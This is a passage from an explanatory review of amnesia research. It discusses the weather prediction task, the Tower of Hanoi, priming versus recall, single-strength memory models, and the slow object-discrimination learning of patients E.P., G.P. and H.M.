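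Neither study's averages show how people arrived at their answers. Here are some ways of doing the task, with the answer each would give in the example above and the highest score possible with it in the 2004 version.

| Strategy | Cards 1, 2 and 4 appear | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh all the cards | Sun | 100% |
| Say "sun" if card 1 is there, otherwise "rain" | Sun | 90% |
| Say "rain" if card 4 is there, otherwise "sun" | Rain | 90% |
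| Learn what each card means on its own, and guess whenever there are two or more | A guess | 65% |

Someone using the last strategy has to learn four facts that are easy to put into words, such as "card 1 means sun". They would then reach the level that both groups reached in 1994 (with slightly different probabilities). So a score of 65% does not prove that a person gradually and unconsciously weighed the evidence.

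Most of the patients in the 2004 study gave answers that best fitted this simple strategy, while the controls used a variety of strategies. But *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* (Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex, 2022) describes a weakness in the method of analysis. Later researchers argued that the method wrongly assigned this strategy to people who were answering at random or switching between strategies, so some of the patients may have had no strategy at all.

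Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues looked instead at how 22 healthy young adults answered each combination. Their task used cartoon sea animals in place of tarot cards, and snow in place of rain. Most people relied on the two strongest cues and considered the weaker ones second. When both strong cues were present and pointed to opposite outcomes, the weaker cues had no effect on their choices. This is the situation in the example, where card 2 ought to decide the answer. Most participants therefore did not weigh all the cues, although the task's designers had assumed that people do.

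They were not necessarily reasoning consciously all the time. In one earlier analysis, people's descriptions of how they had done the task did not always match their answers. *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization*, however, argues that learners, including children, do have insight into what they have learned.

The best evidence for a way of learning that needs no conscious knowledge comes from *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2016). The study compared the usual task with a version in which people see the cards and the weather together and make no predictions during training. Cutting the training time per trial from seven seconds to three reduced people's explicit knowledge in both versions, but reduced their accuracy only in the version without predictions. If people doing the usual task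 had depended on explicit knowledge, their accuracy should have fallen too.

Healthy people can probably learn the task in more than one way, and some change strategy partway through. The double dissociation from 1996 is still good evidence that amnesia and Parkinson's disease affect different kinds of learning. It gives much less support to the common practice of using the total score to measure how well someone's striatum works. Researchers have used the score this way in studies of schizophrenia, Tourette syndrome, dyslexia and other conditions, but Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues argue that it cannot support conclusions about the striatum.

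### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs on one of them, the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

To move the largest of *n* discs, the player must first move all the others to the spare peg, then move the largest disc and put the others back on top of it. The minimum number of moves for *n* discs is therefore twice the minimum for *n* − 1 discs, plus one. One disc takes 1 move, and two to five discs take 3, 7, 15 and 31. In general, *n* discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

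In 1981 Cohen and Suzanne Corkin reported that H.M. could learn the Tower of Hanoi. This was more surprising than his learning of mirror tasks and rotary pursuit, because the puzzle appears to test planning. If a man with almost no declarative memory could improve at it from day to day, procedural learning had to include something close to thinking. Researchers widely adopted the puzzle as the standard test of "cognitive" procedural learning in amnesia.

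Other groups got mixed results. Butters and colleagues asked a small group of amnesic patients, most with Korsakoff's syndrome, to solve a five-disc version eight times over two days. The patients did not improve as the controls did. Beaunieux and colleagues then tested one man with Korsakoff's syndrome on three discs, and he learned as fast as ten healthy people and did just as well an hour and a half later. But a three-disc puzzle takes only seven moves, and he had only three attempts at learning it, so his success is little evidence that he could have learned the five-disc version, which takes 31.

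In 2001 Xu and Corkin tested H.M. again on the Tower of Hanoi, along with another severely amnesic patient, and neither learned the puzzle. This corrected the original report, which Corkin had helped to write. She came to regard the idea that the puzzle measures nondeclarative memory as a long-standing mistake.

Winter, Broman and colleagues (2001) offered an explanation in *The Assessment of Cognitive Procedural Learning in Amnesia*. Their patient M.S., who had hippocampal damage, improved normally within each day but carried over too little from one day to the next. After the formal tests, he discovered the odd–even rule without prompting and used it to solve the puzzle. Under this rule, the smallest disc moves first to the target peg if the number of discs is odd, and to the spare peg if it is even.

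Winter and colleagues infer that M.S. had been looking for a rule all along. On their account, he would work out part of a solution during a session, use it, and forget it by the next day. The explanation fits his scores well, though he is only one patient. By contrast, H.M.'s gains in mirror tracing lasted overnight.

They recommend against testing procedural learning with puzzles that a person could solve with a rule. That may be too strict, because the man who learned to square numbers was also following an algorithm, and he kept improving across separate days without being able to state it. When a rule is available, a good score is ambiguous, so researchers need to check what the person retains overnight and ask what they know.

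A poor score is also ambiguous, because a patient who fails a tower puzzle may have nothing wrong with their procedural learning. In a later study, Beaunieux and colleagues gave 14 people with Korsakoff's syndrome a similar four-disc puzzle, the Tower of Toronto, on four consecutive days. Some learned it and some didn't, and an important difference between them was how badly the disease had affected their executive functions, the abilities used to plan and to resist a tempting wrong move.

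### Predicting failure in advance

Rickard and Grafman (1998), in *Losing Their Configural Mind*, had already described the problem. Researchers can say that a task needs declarative memory if amnesic patients fail it, and that it is procedural if they succeed, so no result could count against the theory. Researchers called the Tower of Hanoi procedural for about twenty years because H.M. appeared to have learned it, but the label did not explain how he or anyone else was solving it.

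To remedy this, they predicted from the structure of a task what amnesic patients would be unable to learn. They proposed that the medial temporal lobe is needed to combine familiar items into new units, and tested this with a task that works like rock, paper, scissors. A black square beats a white one, white beats striped, and striped beats black. A person who learns only how good each square is, and not which square wins in each pair, will rank the squares in some order, say black, white, striped. That order gives the right answer for two of the pairs and the wrong answer for the third, so the person can't be expected to score consistently above 67%.

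Four amnesic patients learned a control task in which each square was always right or always wrong. None reliably learned the circular task, though their healthy controls found it easy. Two patients never consistently exceeded 67%. A third, S.R., averaged 70.6% over 1,008 trials and did not improve with practice. The fourth, B.E., improved and finished well above that limit, but her immediate memory was nearly normal, and Rickard and Grafman suspect that part of her medial temporal lobe still worked.

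They admit that the circular task might simply be harder, which is the usual objection to a single dissociation. But difficulty alone gives no reason to expect the most severely amnesic patients to stop at about two thirds.

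## The same word cues under two instructions

Priming differs from skills like mirror tracing and mirror reading. Schacter and colleagues note that it usually appears after one or a few encounters and is specific to particular items. A person who has just read "motel" is more likely to produce that word, but is no better at reading in general. Priming provides the cleanest comparison in research on amnesia because researchers can measure priming and recall with the same printed sheet, changing only the instruction. Amnesic patients perform normally under the priming instruction and badly under the recall instruction.

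### Incomplete pictures and first letters

*New Method of Testing Long-term Retention with Special Reference to Amnesic Patients* (Warrington and Weiskrantz, 1968) describes tests that used drawings and words with pieces missing. In the picture test, an experimenter showed a very incomplete drawing of a common object, then fuller and fuller versions until the patient could name it. On a second run the patients needed less of each drawing, so they had retained something from the first. H.M. also improved when Milner and her colleagues gave him the test again after an hour, though he did not remember taking it.

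But healthy people improved far more than the patients. Squire, Frascino and colleagues attribute this to the small number of drawings and the short delay in *One-trial perceptual learning in the absence of conscious remembering*. Someone who remembers that the set included a teapot can guess "teapot" from a spout. Declarative memory then helps, even though nobody has asked the person to remember anything.

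Their own experiment used more pictures and much longer delays. It tested five patients with damage to the hippocampus or to more of the medial temporal lobe, and 11 healthy people. Participants saw 40 black-and-white images so degraded that they could name only about a quarter of them. An intact picture followed each image, and for half of the images it showed the same object. In tests a day, a week and more than five months later, both groups were much better at naming the images that had been followed by a picture of the same object. The patients gained as much as the healthy people, and their gain did not shrink over the five months.

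The researchers tested recognition of another set of images after a week. The controls got 86% right and the patients 61%, where guessing would give 50%. G.P., who had the most severe memory impairment and the largest area of damage, did worst of the five patients on the memory tests but improved the most at naming the images.

Warrington and Weiskrantz also used written cues and, according to McAndrews and colleagues, found that amnesic patients remembered normally when given the first letters of words they had studied. Amnesic patients may store memories as well as anyone else and only need better cues to retrieve them. Or the letters may have prompted words the patients had recently read, without the patients recalling anything. To distinguish these explanations, researchers had to give people the same letters with different instructions.

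### "The first word that comes to mind"

In 1984, Peter Graf, Larry Squire and George Mandler had people, including amnesic patients, study a list of words and then showed them three-letter stems, each of which could begin several English words. In the priming test, people completed each stem with the first word that came to mind. In the cued-recall test, they used the stem to help them recall a word from the list. As Paller (1990) summarises in *Recall and Stem-Completion Priming Have Different Electrophysiological Correlates*, the amnesic patients' scores were normal on the priming test and impaired on the cued-recall test. Because both tests used the same stems, harder stems can't explain the patients' impairment in cued recall.

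A patient who had no idea which word was on the list could have written the first word that came to mind and would often have been right. The list had affected what the patients produced, but they could not use that effect when trying to remember.

The baseline for stems is how often people produce the studied word by luck. When Paller gave stems to 12 people who had not seen his list, they produced the listed words 9% of the time, and earlier experiments with similar lists suggested 11%. Take 10% as the baseline, and consider the stem MOT, which could become "mother", "motor", "motion" or "motel". Suppose that 100 people have read "motel" in a list and 40 of them write it. Among 100 people who have not read it, 10 write it anyway. The priming effect is

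40% − 10% = 30 percentage points

If the first group took the test much later and only 10 of them wrote "motel", the effect would be zero, even though one person in ten still gave the studied word. This is roughly what happened in the 1984 study, where priming faded at the same rate in patients and controls and reached chance after about two hours.

The same subtraction does not work well for cued recall, because people who are trying to remember may leave a stem blank. Paller told the healthy people in his cued-recall group to skip a stem if nothing came to mind within five seconds. They took 18 minutes over the same sheets that the priming group finished in 8. Changing the instruction therefore also changes how long people search and how sure they want to be before they answer. Amnesic patients might hold back words that they would have offered as guesses. Caution can't fully explain their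 poor cued recall, though, because patients in other studies also do badly on recognition tests, which require an answer for every item.

The priming instruction only works if people don't notice that their memory is being tested. To hide this, Graf and Schacter (1985), in *Implicit and Explicit Memory for New Associations in Normal and Amnesic Subjects*, first had people fill in the missing letters in celebrities' names, so that the stems would look like another word puzzle. They also included stems that matched no word on the study list, which made up half of the 64, and told people that the memory test would come afterwards.

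If healthy people notice, they can search their memory of the list and raise their scores in a way that amnesic patients cannot. The patients' priming would then look impaired when it was not. Schacter and colleagues describe a check for this. Some people study each word by judging its meaning, others by comparing its numbers of vowels and consonants. Judging meaning greatly improves later recall, so anyone recalling words from the list during the priming test should complete more stems after judging meaning. In several experiments, healthy people completed about as many stems either way.

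Paller found a similar pattern with another method. He showed 24 healthy people words in red and green, and told them to remember the words in one colour and forget the others. In the cued-recall test they did better on the words they had tried to remember, while in the priming test the results for the two sets were almost identical. He also recorded electrical activity from the scalp as people first read the words. This activity differed according to whether they later recalled a word, but not according to whether they later produced it in the priming test. This suggests that recall and priming depend on different processing when a person first reads a word, and not only on how the person searches for it afterwards. But with only 12 people in each group, he could have missed a weak relation between brain activity and priming.

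### Words that were too new for H.M.

H.M. showed normal word-stem completion priming for words he had known before his operation in 1953. Postle and Corkin (1998), in *Impaired word-stem completion priming but intact perceptual identification priming with novel words*, tested him with words that had entered the dictionary after 1965, by which time he could no longer learn vocabulary in the ordinary way. He read the words aloud one at a time and completed stems a minute later. His priming for these words was impaired compared with that of people of similar age and education.

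Corkin and her colleague favoured the explanation that reading a familiar word activates an entry already in a person's vocabulary, which makes that word more likely to come to mind when the person tries to complete the stem. H.M. had no entry for a word like "jacuzzi", so reading it activated nothing.

Yet the new words had left some trace. In another test, the researchers flashed words on a screen so briefly that H.M. could read only about half of them. He read more of the words he had recently seen than of the others, and his gain was as large for the new words as for the old ones. Recently seeing a new word therefore helped him read it, even though it did not help him produce it from three letters. Using only one of these tests would have led a researcher to the wrong conclusion about whether priming in amnesia extends to unfamiliar words.

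Graf and Schacter found that amnesic patients can retain a new link between words they already know. People studied unrelated pairs such as "window" and "shirt", and later completed stems like SHI, each printed beside another word. Both students and amnesic patients wrote "shirt" more often when the word beside the stem was "window". This happened only if they had made up a sentence connecting the two words, not if they had compared the number of vowels in each.

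The two-hour limit also applied only to stems. *Intact and long-lasting repetition priming in amnesia* (1992) reports that amnesic patients named pictures faster at least seven days after seeing them once, and their gain was as large as healthy people's. The patients in Squire's study of degraded images kept their gain for months. Priming also depends on how people encountered the item. Hearing a word instead of reading it reduces or eliminates the later effect on written stems.

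### One memory strength, two noisy tests

Most memory researchers take normal priming with poor recognition as evidence for two memory systems. In *Models of Recognition, Repetition Priming, and Fluency*, Berry, Shanks and colleagues show that a single memory system could produce much the same pattern. Their argument resembles the objection that a report test may be harder than a performance test, but the difference they propose is in how much random variation affects each test's score.

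In their model, every item in a test has a memory strength. New items have an average strength of 0, and studied items have a higher average, μ. Individual items vary around these averages with a standard deviation of σ_f. To decide whether an item is old, the person compares its strength, plus some random noise, with a threshold. The same strength also helps the person to identify the item quickly, but a separate source of noise affects the speed. This noise comes from everything else that makes an item easy or hard to identify, such as how clear a picture is. If σ_e is the standard deviation of a test's noise, the sensitivity of that test to memory is

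μ / √(σ_f² + σ_e²)

Set σ_f at 1, and suppose that amnesia reduces μ from 1 to 0.3. The noise values here are only illustrations.

| Test | Noise (σ_e) | Healthy sensitivity | Amnesic sensitivity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Priming | 4 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Both tests lose 70% of their sensitivity, but researchers would detect the loss in recognition much more easily than the loss in priming. If a person sees 40 studied items and 40 new ones, chance variation in the measured sensitivity has a standard deviation of about √(2/40), or 0.22. With eight patients and eight controls who are otherwise identical, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.11. The loss in recognition is about six times the standard error, so researchers would almost never miss it. The loss in priming is only one and a half times the standard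 error, so they would find it significant about one time in three at best, and the rest of the time they might well report that priming was intact.

Priming tests do tend to be noisier. One way to check is to score each person separately on the odd-numbered and even-numbered trials, then correlate the two sets of scores. In a 48-person experiment reported in *A Single-System Model Predicts Recognition Memory and Repetition Priming in Amnesia*, by Berry, Kessels and colleagues, the correlation was 0.91 for recognition and 0.56 for priming.

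The model also makes the risky prediction that a good enough test should find impaired priming in amnesia. The same experiment tested this with 24 people who had Korsakoff's syndrome, an unusually large group for this field, and 24 controls. Everyone judged whether 40 pictured objects were larger or smaller than a shoebox. A few minutes later they saw those objects and 40 new ones in fragments, and pressed a key to reveal more of each picture, in up to ten steps, until they could name the object. They then said whether they had seen it in the first part.

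Recognition sensitivity was 2.64 in the controls and 1.00 in the patients. The controls named old objects 0.68 of a step earlier than new ones, and the patients 0.35 of a step earlier. The patients' recognition was therefore 62% lower than the controls', and their priming 49% lower. In the simplest form of the model, a single memory strength would reduce both by the same proportion, and the measurements are too imprecise to rule this out.

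The evidence for the priming deficit is weak, though. The difference was significant on a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction, but it would not have been significant at the usual 5% level on a two-tailed test. It was also only marginally significant when Berry and colleagues left out people who had never made some kinds of recognition response, and they advise a little caution about it.

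The two measures were also related for individual objects. The patients tended to name an object from less of the picture when they went on to call it "old", even if it was new. There would be no reason for this if recognition and priming came from completely independent memories. But the patients always named an object just before judging it, so the ease of naming may have prompted the answer "old". Berry and colleagues reply that other researchers found similar relations when they gave the two tests separately.

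A theory with two memories can also explain the result if items that are strong in one tend to be strong in the other. If that correlation is perfect and the average strengths are equal, the two-memory model makes the same predictions as the single-strength model, so results can favour the single-strength model only because it is simpler. When Berry and colleagues fitted the two-memory model to each group's pooled data, the best-fitting correlation was 1.

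The argument about small samples also applies to healthy older adults. *Age effects on explicit and implicit memory* concludes that priming declines with age, but less than explicit memory does, and that most studies have been too small or too unreliable to detect the decline.

### The problem of unequal baselines

Arne Ostergaard had already questioned the idea of normal priming in amnesia, for a different reason. Amnesic patients are often slower to identify words, which gives them more room to improve. If a healthy person takes one second to read a blurred word and a patient takes two, a 10% gain saves the healthy person 0.1 seconds and the patient 0.2. A patient could therefore have a smaller proportional gain and still appear normal. When Ostergaard compared patients and controls with equal baselines, the patients showed less priming.

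Hamann, Squire and Schacter (1995), in *Perceptual Thresholds and Priming in Amnesia*, replied by measuring how easily amnesic patients identify words in a wide range of conditions. With some exceptions, the patients' baselines and priming were both normal, so slow identification wasn't inflating their priming scores. The objection therefore applies to some experiments but not others. It doesn't undermine the deficit in the Korsakoff study, because the patients and controls in that study identified new objects about equally well.

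A supporter of two memory systems can explain the deficit by supposing that the controls remembered some of the objects and used that knowledge to name them early, as in the first experiments with incomplete drawings. Berry and colleagues think this unlikely. People in their study had seen only whole pictures beforehand, so they could not have learned which fragments went with which name. In a related experiment, telling healthy adults in advance whether the next item would be old or new did not increase their priming. Neither argument rules out that a person who remembers a guitar will recognise one sooner from a few fragments.

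### Patients who recognise nothing

In the single-strength model, a patient whose recognition is truly at chance has a μ of zero and should show no priming. E.P., a profoundly amnesic man who could learn over many sessions which of two objects was correct, seems to contradict this. He consistently scored at chance on recognition tests, but his priming was comparable to healthy people's. Berry and colleagues accept that such patients particularly challenge their model.

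*Intact conceptual priming in the absence of declarative memory* (2004) describes five memory-impaired patients who took tests of priming for meaning. In one test, they studied the word "tent" and later said what "canvas" brought to mind. In another, they studied "lemon" and later decided whether a lemon was a type of fruit. All five showed normal priming after five minutes, but the two with the most severe amnesia scored at chance on matched recognition tests.

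A patient who scores at chance on recognition may still have a μ above zero. A short recognition test could easily miss a μ of 0.1, for example. With the noise values above, the patient's sensitivity on the priming test would then be about 0.02, compared with 0.24 for healthy people. A single session with 40 studied and 40 new items could not reliably distinguish the two, because the chance variation is about 0.22. Reducing that variation to 0.1 would take around 200 of each. One patient's normal priming in one session is therefore weak evidence against the model. E.P.'s results are much stronger evidence because he showed the pattern repeatedly.

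Three of the patients in the Korsakoff study also showed some priming although their recognition was at or near chance. Their average priming effect was 0.59 of a step, close to the controls' 0.68. The single-strength model predicted slightly better recognition and less priming than they showed. A model with two independent memories fitted two of these patients best, and the single-strength model fitted the third best, but all the differences in fit were small.

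Nobody has found a secure example of the opposite pattern, which would make this a double dissociation. In the 1990s, damage to the right occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, appeared to impair visual priming but not recognition. Later studies did not confirm this finding.

### What one strength cannot do

The view that priming and recognition are separate remains common. *Conflicts between priming and episodic retrieval* (Weller, Recio and colleagues, 2024) starts from this view and cites spared priming as part of the evidence. But even if the two are separate, one can still affect the other. In an experiment described in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, people were more likely to call a word "old" if it had been primed, whether or not they had studied it. Priming can thus influence what people report about the past without making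 the report more accurate.

Supporters of a single strength have extended the argument to memory for context, such as where or how a person encountered an item. People tend to show more priming for items whose context they remember correctly. Lange and Berry (2021), in *Explaining the association between repetition priming and source memory*, found that this held even when people had no chance to make recognition judgements. The relation was notably weaker when identification speed could not influence people's answers about context, so at least part of it may come from people using that speed as a clue.

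If recognition and priming depend on a single memory strength, a treatment that weakens memory can reduce recognition a lot and priming a little. Opposite effects would be harder to explain, because a single strength cannot rise for one test and fall for the other. Berry, Ward and Shanks (2017) investigated one supposed example in *Does Study Duration Have Opposite Effects on Recognition and Repetition Priming*. Across their experiments, studying items for longer improved recognition and either had no detectable effect on priming or improved it slightly, which is consistent with the single-strength model.

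A second example has held up better. In 1983 Larry Jacoby had healthy people either read a word such as "cold" or produce it as the opposite of "hot". They later recognised more of the words they had produced, but when words flashed briefly on a screen, they were better at identifying the ones they had read. Other researchers have since found the same reversal with spoken words, although some ways of having people produce the words do not reduce priming. A theory of two partly linked memories could explain both Jacoby's result and the relations that Berry and colleagues found for individual objects, but it could also have explained almost any other result.

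## Two patients who learned which objects were correct but could not sort them

E.P., who had normal priming but recognised nothing, could also learn in a much slower way. In 2005 Peter Bayley, Jennifer Frascino and Larry Squire reported in *Nature* that E.P. and another man, G.P., had learned over many weeks to pick the correct object from each of eight pairs. When the researchers asked the two men to sort the same objects into correct and incorrect, the men did about as well as someone guessing.

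### E.P. and G.P.

In 1992, when he was 70, E.P. caught viral encephalitis, an infection of the brain. He recovered but could no longer form conscious memories. He had also lost his memories of the 40 to 50 years before the illness and some of his knowledge of words, though he could still recall his childhood on a farm in California. UC San Diego's *Gone, But Not Forgotten* describes him as tall and agreeable, with a sense of humour and a fascination with the computers used to test him. Squire's group visited his house about 200 times. After his death, they found that the disease had destroyed the hippocampus and amygdala on both sides and that nearby regions had shrunk.

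H.M. could learn a few facts, and Squire thinks this was because the surgeon had left some of the relevant tissue. Squire says of E.P.'s ability to learn, "It really was absolutely zero." That can only be true of learning that E.P. could report, since E.P. did learn which objects were correct.

G.P. also had large lesions of the medial temporal lobe after encephalitis. Patients with such severe amnesia are useful for studying slow learning. If someone with milder amnesia improves over several weeks, a little surviving declarative memory may be responsible, but that explanation is much less plausible for E.P. and G.P.

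### Learning eight pairs

One object in each pair was always correct. Each pair came up five times in a 40-trial session, and the patients learned only by choosing an object and finding out whether they were right. Healthy controls mastered the task within three sessions.

E.P. scored 45% in his first session and 85% in his 36th. G.P. went from 55% to 92.5% in 28 sessions. Guessing would give 50%, so both men started with no knowledge of which objects were correct and learned a good deal.

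At the start of each session, neither man could describe the task, the instructions or the objects. When the researchers asked one of them how he knew which object to choose, he pointed to his head and answered, "It's here, and somehow or another the hand goes for it," according to a 2005 release from UC San Diego.

Squire had not expected the patients to do so well. He told BioEd Online, in *humans learn without explicit thought*, that he had thought people's efforts to use declarative memory would dominate their performance. Even a patient with no usable declarative memory may try to remember, or make up a reason for choosing one object.

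### Sorting sixteen objects

The researchers then gave the patients all 16 objects and asked them to separate the correct ones from the incorrect ones. E.P. put nine of the 16 in the right group (56.3%), and G.P. put eight (50%).

With only sixteen objects, the test could have missed a weak ability to sort in either man. A person who sorts correctly 65% of the time on average would get nine or fewer right in about three tests out of ten. But scores this low would have been very unlikely if the men had been able to sort the objects as well as they chose between them.

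The two patients had retained what they learned. According to the release, they were choosing the correct object 95% and 100% of the time by the end of the study.

Sorting changed several things at once. The patients saw many objects instead of two, had to judge each object without its usual partner, and had to say whether it was correct instead of choosing between objects. But the objects were the same, and a healthy person who had learned that the comb was correct and the cup was not would have found the task trivial.

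Squire takes the failure as a sign of two kinds of knowledge. Declarative memory is flexible, meaning that a person can use it in situations unlike the one where they learned it. E.P. and G.P. had acquired rigid knowledge, which guided their behaviour in the situation they had practised in but was of little or no use outside it.

This result counts against Stanley and Krakauer's argument that patients like H.M. retain only smoother and more precise movements. Reaching for the comb is not a smoother movement than reaching for the cup. What E.P. and G.P. retained affected which object they reached for, not just how well they reached. But it also differed from knowledge of a fact, because someone who knows that the comb is correct can use that knowledge to sort the objects.

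### Habits

The neuroscientist Mortimer Mishkin proposed that monkeys learn tasks like this one by habit. In his theory, a habit is an automatic connection between a stimulus and a response. Reward builds up this connection gradually, and it involves no memory of earlier occasions. Mishkin thought habits depend on the striatum.

The striatum does receive the right kinds of signal. Squire describes how the cortex sends it information about what the animal sees and does, while dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrain send information about reward. These cells respond most strongly to a reward the animal did not expect and not at all to one it fully predicted. A lucky guess early in training could therefore change the connection a lot, while a correct choice late in training would change it very little.

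The best evidence that habits can form without the medial temporal lobe came from monkeys. In the standard experiment, a monkey sees 20 pairs of objects once a day, with food always under the same object in each pair. Monkeys with damage to the medial temporal lobe learned which objects had food under them at the same rate as intact monkeys.

In *Human amnesia and animal models of amnesia*, Squire, Zola-Morgan and Chen (1988) gave people with amnesia several tests designed for monkeys. The patients were markedly impaired on the version with one presentation a day, although the monkeys had learned it normally, and they also did badly with eight pairs. Those who scored better were also better at stating the principle of the tasks and at describing and recognising the objects. The patients probably improved by using whatever declarative memory they still had, so the tests provided no evidence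 of a separate habit system in people.

### Why H.M. seemed unable to learn

If better scores came only from leftover declarative memory, someone with almost no declarative memory should learn nothing. Hood, Postle and Corkin (1999), in *An evaluation of the concurrent discrimination task as a measure of habit*, tested this prediction with H.M., who was 69 when they began. They used ten pairs of household objects, such as a sponge and a toy boat, and hid a dime under the correct object in each pair. He saw each pair six times a day for six days.

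In the first experiment H.M. pointed to his choice. He got 60% right on the first day and 50% on the last, while healthy people improved from 46.7% to 90% in a single day. He usually explained that he had picked the object on the opposite side from last time, the most useful object, or the one he would most like to own.

Monkeys reach for the object itself, and a habit in Mishkin's sense links a stimulus to a movement. So four months later, Hood and colleagues had H.M. reach for his choice and push it aside. This time he improved from 41.7% to 61.7%, a small but statistically significant gain. Six months after that, they repeated the procedure for seven days, but he did not improve. P.N., a woman of 62 whose amnesia was about as severe as his, did not improve either.

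Hood and colleagues concluded that people cannot learn the task by habit, at least as researchers usually give it. E.P. and G.P. later learned a very similar task, and the most obvious difference between the studies is the amount of practice.

| Learner | Trials | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls, 2005 | Up to 120 | Learned the eight pairs |
| H.M., in each experiment | 360 or 420 | No reliable learning |
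| P.N. | 360 | No learning |
| G.P. | 1,120 | 92.5% correct |
| E.P. | 1,440 | 85% correct |

H.M. saw each pair 36 times in the first experiment, while E.P. saw each of his 180 times. If E.P. had improved at a steady rate, he would have gained only about ten percentage points in his first 360 trials, which a researcher could easily have put down to chance. A study the length of Hood and colleagues' would then have found "no learning" even though E.P. was learning.

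H.M.'s three experiments used the same objects and total 1,140 trials, about as many as G.P. needed, but the two totals are not comparable. To guard against favourite objects, the researchers showed H.M. every pair once before each experiment and made the object he did not choose the correct one. Any habit he had kept from an earlier experiment would therefore have counted against him. For example, if he had acquired a slight habit of reaching for the toy boat by the end of the second experiment, he would have tended to choose it again in the preliminary test six months later, and the sponge would then have become correct.

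Hood and colleagues were not worried that learning would carry over between experiments, because H.M. remembered nothing about testing from one visit to the next. However, what a patient can report is a poor guide to which habits he has kept. H.M. scored below chance (40%) on the first day of the third experiment, but this is only weak evidence of a habit kept from earlier testing. P.N. started at 36.7% without ever having seen the task, and an ordinary preference for certain objects would have the same effect as an old habit.

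The same precaution makes the gain in the second experiment weaker evidence of learning. H.M. started below 50%, perhaps because the researchers had made his less preferred objects the correct ones. If his preferences then drifted, his score would have risen towards 50% without any learning, and that rise would account for nearly half of the improvement.

H.M.'s conscious theories about the task may also have hidden a habit by leading him to override it. By the third day of the last experiment he was consistently choosing the "most useful" object, so the researchers encouraged him to follow his gut feeling. He mostly went on as before, although he kept changing his mind about which objects were useful. But H.M. did no better on the rounds when he reported no strategy, and P.N., who had no consistent strategy, also failed.

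Another of their tests shows how much the question matters. After the last experiment, the researchers showed H.M. each object next to a similar new one, such as a red toothbrush next to a green one, and asked which he had seen before. He got 65% right after an hour. They repeated the test three times the next day without telling him whether he was right, and he scored 75%, 90% and 90%. P.N. scored at chance. H.M. had therefore retained something about what the objects looked like without learning which of them hid a dime.

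### How much practice monkeys need

Comparing patients with monkeys is hard because researchers tested monkeys on two versions of the task. In one version, monkeys saw 20 pairs once a day, and those with and without brain damage reached 90% correct in fewer than 300 trials. In the other, monkeys saw fewer pairs but saw each one several times a day, as H.M. and E.P. did. Many research groups found that brain-damaged monkeys were impaired on this second version.

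Hood and colleagues list three studies in which monkeys had to reach 97.5% correct with repeated pairs.

| Study | Intact monkeys, trials needed | Monkeys with medial temporal damage, trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 330 | 902 |
| B | 456 | 1,426 |
| C | 530 | 1,100 |

E.P. and G.P., with 1,440 and 1,120 trials, fall close to the range for the damaged monkeys, though neither man had quite reached 97.5% by the end of training. The healthy people differed more from their monkey counterparts, needing 120 trials at most. Much of the supposed difference between the species arose because researchers compared people and monkeys on different versions of the task and stopped the human tests after a few hundred trials.

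Hood and colleagues considered this possibility in 1999 and suggested that an intact monkey can memorise a few pairs that are repeated often, but not 20 pairs with a day between presentations. On the harder version, intact monkeys would have to rely on habit and would lose their advantage over monkeys with brain damage. Healthy people can memorise either set, so amnesic patients look impaired on both. Whether a patient counts as impaired therefore depends partly on how the controls do the task, as it does in forecasting the weather from cards. Researchers might have to wait weeks or months between presentations to keep healthy people from memorising the pairs.

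This explanation implied that amnesic patients would succeed given as many trials as the damaged monkeys. Hood and colleagues doubted this prediction because Squire's group had tested patients for 20 days without finding significant learning. The 2005 result supports it. The result is also a reason to count presentations of each pair as well as days, since one presentation a day for 20 days gives a patient only 20 chances to learn each pair.

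More practice may not be the whole explanation. E.P. and G.P. learned eight pairs instead of ten, and their training was spread over months instead of a week. H.M. had also taken anti-epileptic drugs for many years. Some researchers think the brain-damaged monkeys were slow on repeated pairs because surgeons had accidentally injured a neighbouring visual area. If so, the monkeys' similarity to E.P. and G.P. would be partly a coincidence.

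The 2005 study also did not show that E.P. and G.P. used the striatum. The word "habit" fits their learning because it was slow, unconscious and rigid. The psychologist David Gaffan proposed instead that the monkeys succeeded by learning to associate each object with reward. But if E.P. had learned that the comb itself was good, he should have been able to put it in the right group when he saw it without the cup. His failure to sort is easier to explain if he had learned a response to a particular situation.

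### Sentences with one word changed

Three years before the object study, Bayley and Squire tried to teach E.P. facts. Over 12 weeks they repeatedly showed him short sentences, including one about a shark killing an octopus, according to the science website Hayadan. They tested him by leaving out the last word, and he slowly became better at supplying it.

When the researchers replaced the verb in the sentence with a synonym, E.P. could no longer give the right answer. A person who has learned that a shark killed an octopus can also say what the shark slaughtered. So this was probably not declarative memory, even though the answer was a word and the sentence stated a fact. E.P. seems to have learned to respond to a certain string of words with another word, much as he would later learn to respond to a certain pair of objects by reaching for one of them.

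E.P.'s answers also show that "report test" can be a misleading label. They were reports in form, but they probably drew on the same kind of rigid learning that he showed by reaching, and only the change of wording revealed this.

Some of what amnesic patients learn is flexible. In 1988 Shimamura and Squire taught sentences to a group of patients and tested them with either the original wording or a paraphrase. The patients remembered less than healthy people, but they transferred what they had learned to the new wording normally. Other researchers taught amnesic patients computer terms such as "modem" and found that the knowledge transferred poorly. Those patients were learning unfamiliar words and meanings, whereas Shimamura and Squire's sentences described everyday events. The severity of the amnesia probably matters as well. A patient who retains some declarative memory can learn a little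 in the ordinary, flexible way, which E.P. could not do.

### A hidden ability or a narrow one?

The sorting test arguably failed to detect what E.P. and G.P. knew. They clearly had information about which objects were correct, since they used it in nearly every trial of the original task. A researcher who had given them only the sorting test would have concluded that months of practice had taught them nothing.

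A change of format helped L.S.J., the former pilot, because it stopped her forgetting the aim of her task. To argue the same for E.P. and G.P., one would have to name something they lacked that sorting requires besides knowing which objects are correct. They might, for example, have lost track of the instruction while looking over so many objects, although people with amnesia can usually keep a simple instruction in mind for as long as they are working on it.

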